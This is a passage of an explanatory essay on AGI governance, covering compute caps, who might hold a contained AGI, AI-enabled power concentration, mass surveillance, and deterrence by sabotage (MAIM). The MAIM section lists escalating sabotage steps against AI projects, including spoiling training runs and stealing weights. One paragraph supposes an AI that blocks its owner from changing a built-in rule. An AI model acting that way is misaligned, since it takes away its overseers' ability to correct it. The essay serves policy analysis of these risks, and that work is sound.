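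A general cap also misses dangerous models that need little compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, which took only about 10²⁰ operations to train. They warn that similar specialized tools could help people develop biological weapons. A cap low enough to prevent such tools would also prevent much ordinary medical research.

American controls on chip exports are a further reason for doubt. An essay in *Lawfare* argues that three years of tightening restrictions did not give the United States a lasting lead over China, and that the gap narrowed. A worldwide cap would work differently, because it would also stop American companies from training the larger models that Chinese companies are accused of distilling. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since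 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Rules that those two countries enforced at home would therefore cover most of it. But the amount of new capacity is doubling every nine months, so inspectors will have much more hardware to track if governments wait.

Even a temporary cap would slow the leading developers and let smaller ones catch up, so defenders would gradually lose the advantage of having better AI than attackers. The threat would also change more slowly, so a hospital that needs five years to replace its computers could prepare for attacks that experts can already foresee, rather than attacks by models that nobody has built yet. However, if governments introduced the cap after somebody had trained an AGI, it would not stop anyone who obtained the weights from running them.

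## Who would hold a contained AGI, and what could go wrong?

An AGI kept from the public would still be held by someone, such as a company or government. Such a holder is very unlikely to want mass murder for its own sake, but it already has far more power than an ordinary person, and an AGI would give it more. Someone who accepts every argument against distribution may therefore still fear the holder more than the public.

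### The possible holders

| Holder | What it could do with an AGI | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Outcompete other businesses, influence elections, decide who gets access | Its government, and to a lesser extent its staff and customers |
| One state | Combine the AGI with an army, a police force and the power to make laws | Its courts, legislature and voters, while officials still obey them; foreign states |
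| A few rival states | Each could do the same at home | The other states, through threats, sabotage or war |
| An international body | Set rules for every country and deny any of them an AGI | Its member states, while they are still strong enough to resist |

A company is the easiest holder to stop, because it has to obey a government. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company turned the models off for everyone. But a government that can shut down an AGI can also demand to use it, so the company might not stay in control of it for long.

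Some Americans want the state to control AGI from the start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to see such a project as a bid for world domination and try to stop it. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily find and missiles could destroy.

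If several rival states each had an AGI, they could resist one another's demands. But this would do little to protect citizens from their own governments, because foreign rivals have no particular reason to defend those citizens.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "CERN for AI", an international project named after the physics laboratory that many European countries run together. They compare it to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and policymakers have shown little interest in the AI version. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no independent country would be left to show that people could live differently. A body that only guarded an AGI would need fewer powers than a world government, but still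 enough to make an unwilling superpower obey.

### Why a holder might not need anyone else

Even a dictator depends on other people. Workers produce goods and pay taxes, officials carry out orders, and soldiers put down resistance. Any of these groups can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

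An AGI could remove this dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large numbers of AI agents would in effect turn "capital into labor". A holder with enough computers could run the equivalent of millions of engineers and clerks and would have little to fear from a strike. A government funded by the AGI's output would not have to bargain with taxpayers. It would also have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, which states have built partly because they need skilled and healthy workers.

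Armed drones and robots could do the same for soldiers. Human soldiers can refuse to fight, but obedient machines would not. Surveillance would need fewer people too. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. An AGI could read everyone's messages without informers.

Voters would lose power last, and perhaps without any change in the law. An election removes a leader only if officials and soldiers stop obeying the loser. A leader who no longer needs them could lose and refuse to leave.

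Secrets are also easier to keep when fewer people are involved. Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is over 99.99%. If an AGI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 10%.

Solving alignment would not prevent any of this, because an AGI that perfectly obeys its owner would be more useful for seizing power than one that sometimes disobeys. Having a trustworthy leader in control would not remove the danger either, since their successor may be untrustworthy.

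Besides an AGI that gives expert advice, the argument assumes a holder with robots, factories and electricity, which people would have to build and maintain for years. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics of very rapid change make a similar point about inventions, which still have to go through procurement and production. Workers and soldiers would therefore keep some power for a while after the first AGI. They could use that power to demand limits on the holder, but only if they recognized the danger while the holder still needed them.

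### Would distribution spread the power?

Publishing an AGI's weights would end the holder's monopoly on the model, but others would still need data centres to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has for running them.

Suppose one copy of an AGI needs eight chips. A company with 800,000 chips can run 100,000 copies, while a person who rents eight can run one. Even after the weights become public, the company has 100,000 times as much expert labour as that person. If a million people each rented eight chips for an hour a day, they would run an average of about 42,000 copies at a time. But they would probably rent from a few large companies, which could refuse to serve them.

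Distribution would mainly help organizations that already have a lot of compute, such as other technology companies and middle-sized countries. This would still be useful, because ten powerful organizations can't conspire as easily as one can act alone. An opposition party or newspaper could also find an illegal payment in a budget with less compute than the government has. With its own copy of the model, it could do this even if the government ordered every hosted service to cut it off.

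People who want to spread power could also try to spread the chips. Some opponents of export controls argue that they concentrate power and that sellers should supply anyone who can pay. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this because the buyers would include hostile states. Even without export controls, most individuals and poor countries could not afford a data centre.

### How containment could lead to mass surveillance

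If AGI becomes able to run on a home computer, inspectors who used to watch a few hundred data centres will have to watch homes, like the landowners' plots in Toner's uranium example. From outside, running a dangerous model may look much like playing a video game. This is a bigger problem under strict containment, which fails if even a few people escape notice.

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is the extreme case. People would have to wear a recording device, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag", except in places that have enough sensors of their own. Officers on duty day and night could question the wearer through the device, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. Encryption would not hide what people typed or had on their screens, because the cameras would record both. The system would blur intimate body parts, and people and AI would monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

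Bostrom's figure of $140 per person is an assumption about what the system might cost per year once cameras, data storage and AI become cheap enough. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall by reducing crime and the need for courts and prisons.

A bigger practical difficulty is that the system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose 800 people in the world are preparing an attack, and the system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 792 attackers and about 8 million innocent people, roughly 10,000 for each attacker. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

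Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon, and he does not judge whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. He warns that despots could use it to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and that people who knew somebody might be watching could become more timid and conventional.

He does give two reasons why a government might accept the risk. First, a system built carefully in calm times could prevent a worse one from being built in a panic after an attack. Second, designers could use what he calls "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and officials see only the information they need. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely it is in practice. It would also require the parties to stay independent of a government that could constantly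 monitor them.

### What could less intrusive enforcement achieve?

Bostrom suggests that governments could start with the fields where a catastrophe seems most likely. In biology, they could vet laboratory staff and suppliers' customers, track important equipment, and protect whistleblowers. These measures would affect thousands of specialists but not most people.

For AGI, the equivalent is to inspect large data centres. Companies and governments resist this because an inspector might learn their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead examine the code and commands inside the building and report only whether the owner was following the rules. The owner could then delete the AI's records, which isn't possible with a human inspector's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the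 AI.

Inspections and controls on materials would not stop a person with a leaked model and a home computer from attacking other computers. Less intrusive enforcement is therefore enough only if containment needs to last just a few years and can allow some misuse. Governments that demand permanent and nearly perfect containment will keep finding reasons to make enforcement more intrusive.

### Rivalry between states

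Neither the United States nor China would be reassured if the other kept an AGI from its own public. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race between them: the country that starts it may lose, it may cause a war, and the winner may lose control of what it builds. They write that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so an American rush to win could provoke China into competing.

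A race could cause war partly because nobody can count AI ability as they can count missiles. Two countries might each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. A country might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still attack first.

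AGI could also make peace easier, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge. It could help inspectors check whether countries are keeping their agreements, and faster economic growth might leave countries with less to fight over. But these benefits would come mostly after AGI had spread, while the temptation to attack would be greatest just before one country got it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when a state might go to war to gain the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival.

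### Is deploying an AGI an act of aggression?

In 2023, people writing about AI safety online debated whether deploying an AGI would be a hostile act even if its makers had aligned it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever builds an AGI puts everyone at risk, including billions of people who never agreed to it. A good result would not excuse this, just as a successful operation does not excuse a surgeon who operated on a stranger without permission.
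2. If the AGI works as intended, it serves its makers' values, and it may give them enough power to impose those values on everyone else.
3. Many people would find the resulting world intolerable, for religious or political reasons or because they want their work to matter.
4. Some of the states that feel threatened have nuclear weapons, and they may attack before the AGI is ready.

Supporters conclude that people should instead build specialized tools, such as systems that predict protein shapes, and let humans choose the goals.

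Critics replied that much the same argument would condemn the Industrial Revolution, which also transformed the lives of people who had not consented to it. They pointed out that there are many steps between inventing something and conquering the world with it, and that nobody calls the Wright brothers' flight an act of war just because others later dropped bombs from aeroplanes. If many groups had AGIs, perhaps none could impose its values. They also objected that delay harms people without their consent, including patients who die of diseases an AGI could have helped to cure.

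These replies are convincing if AGI develops gradually and many people have it, but much weaker if one holder suddenly gains an enormous lead, which was the main case the argument's supporters had in mind. Containment by a single state would be closer to that case than wide distribution would. But distribution doesn't solve the problem of consent, because releasing an AGI also exposes people to a danger they did not choose.

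### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to act on such fears. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. The rivals could take increasingly severe steps:

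1. Spy on the developer's staff and messages.
2. Secretly spoil training runs, or steal the weights.
3. Openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies.
4. Destroy data centres or power plants with missiles.
5. Attack or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The main precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues think large AI projects are just as vulnerable. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

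They want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses, putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They also want governments to promise not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

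Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists several ways in which MAIM is weaker than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could move towards superintelligence without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Sabotage may also fail, because the victim can rebuild a data centre or train the model elsewhere. And an attack could start the war it was supposed to prevent. In 2018, the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

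In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a better training method. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had cost relatively little to train. A country could also make the opposite mistake and attack a data centre its rival was building for ordinary cloud computing. If each side expects the other to attack on weak evidence, both have a reason to attack first.

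Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They propose a clear threshold for acting, which a rival crosses when it lets many AIs design their successors without human researchers. They expect that process to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. Nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

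Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise an objection that is harder to answer. A country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the country down and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if it refused every warning, its rivals would know it was hostile and could consider stronger measures. MAIM is therefore useful for causing delay, but its success may depend on threats of war.

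In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would work if the United States were leading. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The numbers are his personal judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not.

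MAIM may also become more dangerous with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments could deliberately increase their ability to both observe and sabotage each other's projects.

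MAIM also conflicts with the need to keep an AGI's weights secure. Delaney suggests that a government preferring MAIM to a race should not aim for the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what it is doing and disable its projects without missiles. But the same weakness would let a foreign agency steal the weights. If the weights then became public, sabotage would be useless, because nobody could disable every computer with a copy.

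Other proposals rely less on threats. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. They would be using force to uphold an agreed limit, whereas under MAIM each country decides for itself when to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival that got AGI first would gain less from it. The United States would then have less reason to start a war, because it wouldn't expect to lose everything.

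### What could limit the holders?

**Shared control** would require several parties to agree before anyone could use an AGI for something dangerous. Suppose each of three independent parties has a 10% chance of approving an abuse. If all three must agree, the chance of abuse falls to 0.1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the AGI will be unavailable in 27% of emergencies. The protection also disappears if one government appoints all three, or if one of them can secretly copy the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a simpler form of shared control for rival states, a joint switch that could turn off AI projects.

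Companies also divide control in their own ways, but these can leave outsiders with very little of it. Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 gives a trust the power to elect most of the company's board. The trustees are not allowed to directly own Anthropic stock, so they don't profit personally from a higher share price. On almost everything else, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this power if fewer than three of the seven remain in that company for 90 days. The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks, but investors also could not stop the founders from taking risks.

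**Outside inspection** can reveal abuses the holder would prefer to hide. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of the research group METR access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

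Bank examiners are backed by a government that can fine or close a bank. METR's employees can publish a warning, but others have to act on it. Inspectors of a government's AGI would be in a weaker position, because the government they were criticizing might control the courts and police. They would be safer if they reported to several countries at once, though few governments would let foreigners examine their most valuable secret.

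Another possibility is to build limits into the AGI. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a new AI without that rule. The AI could be trained in the same way to refuse to help a leader cancel an election. Rivals and citizens would need to verify that the AI had the rule and that its holder had no copy without it. An AI that blocked its owner from changing the rule would also be harder to correct if the rule turned out to be wrong.

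**Guaranteed sharing of benefits** could give everyone part of the wealth from a contained AGI, through payments or free services. This would address the complaint that containment makes a few people rich, but would not by itself give anyone else power. Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, which they can do without losing control of it.

A promise to share also needs some means of enforcement. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself to respect China's independence after gaining complete military superiority, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. A holder that no longer needed workers, soldiers or voters could break a promise to them just as easily. The promise would be more secure if other countries and institutions kept control of something the holder needed, such as the factories that make its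 chips or the data centres that run the AGI, because they could cut off access if the payments stopped.
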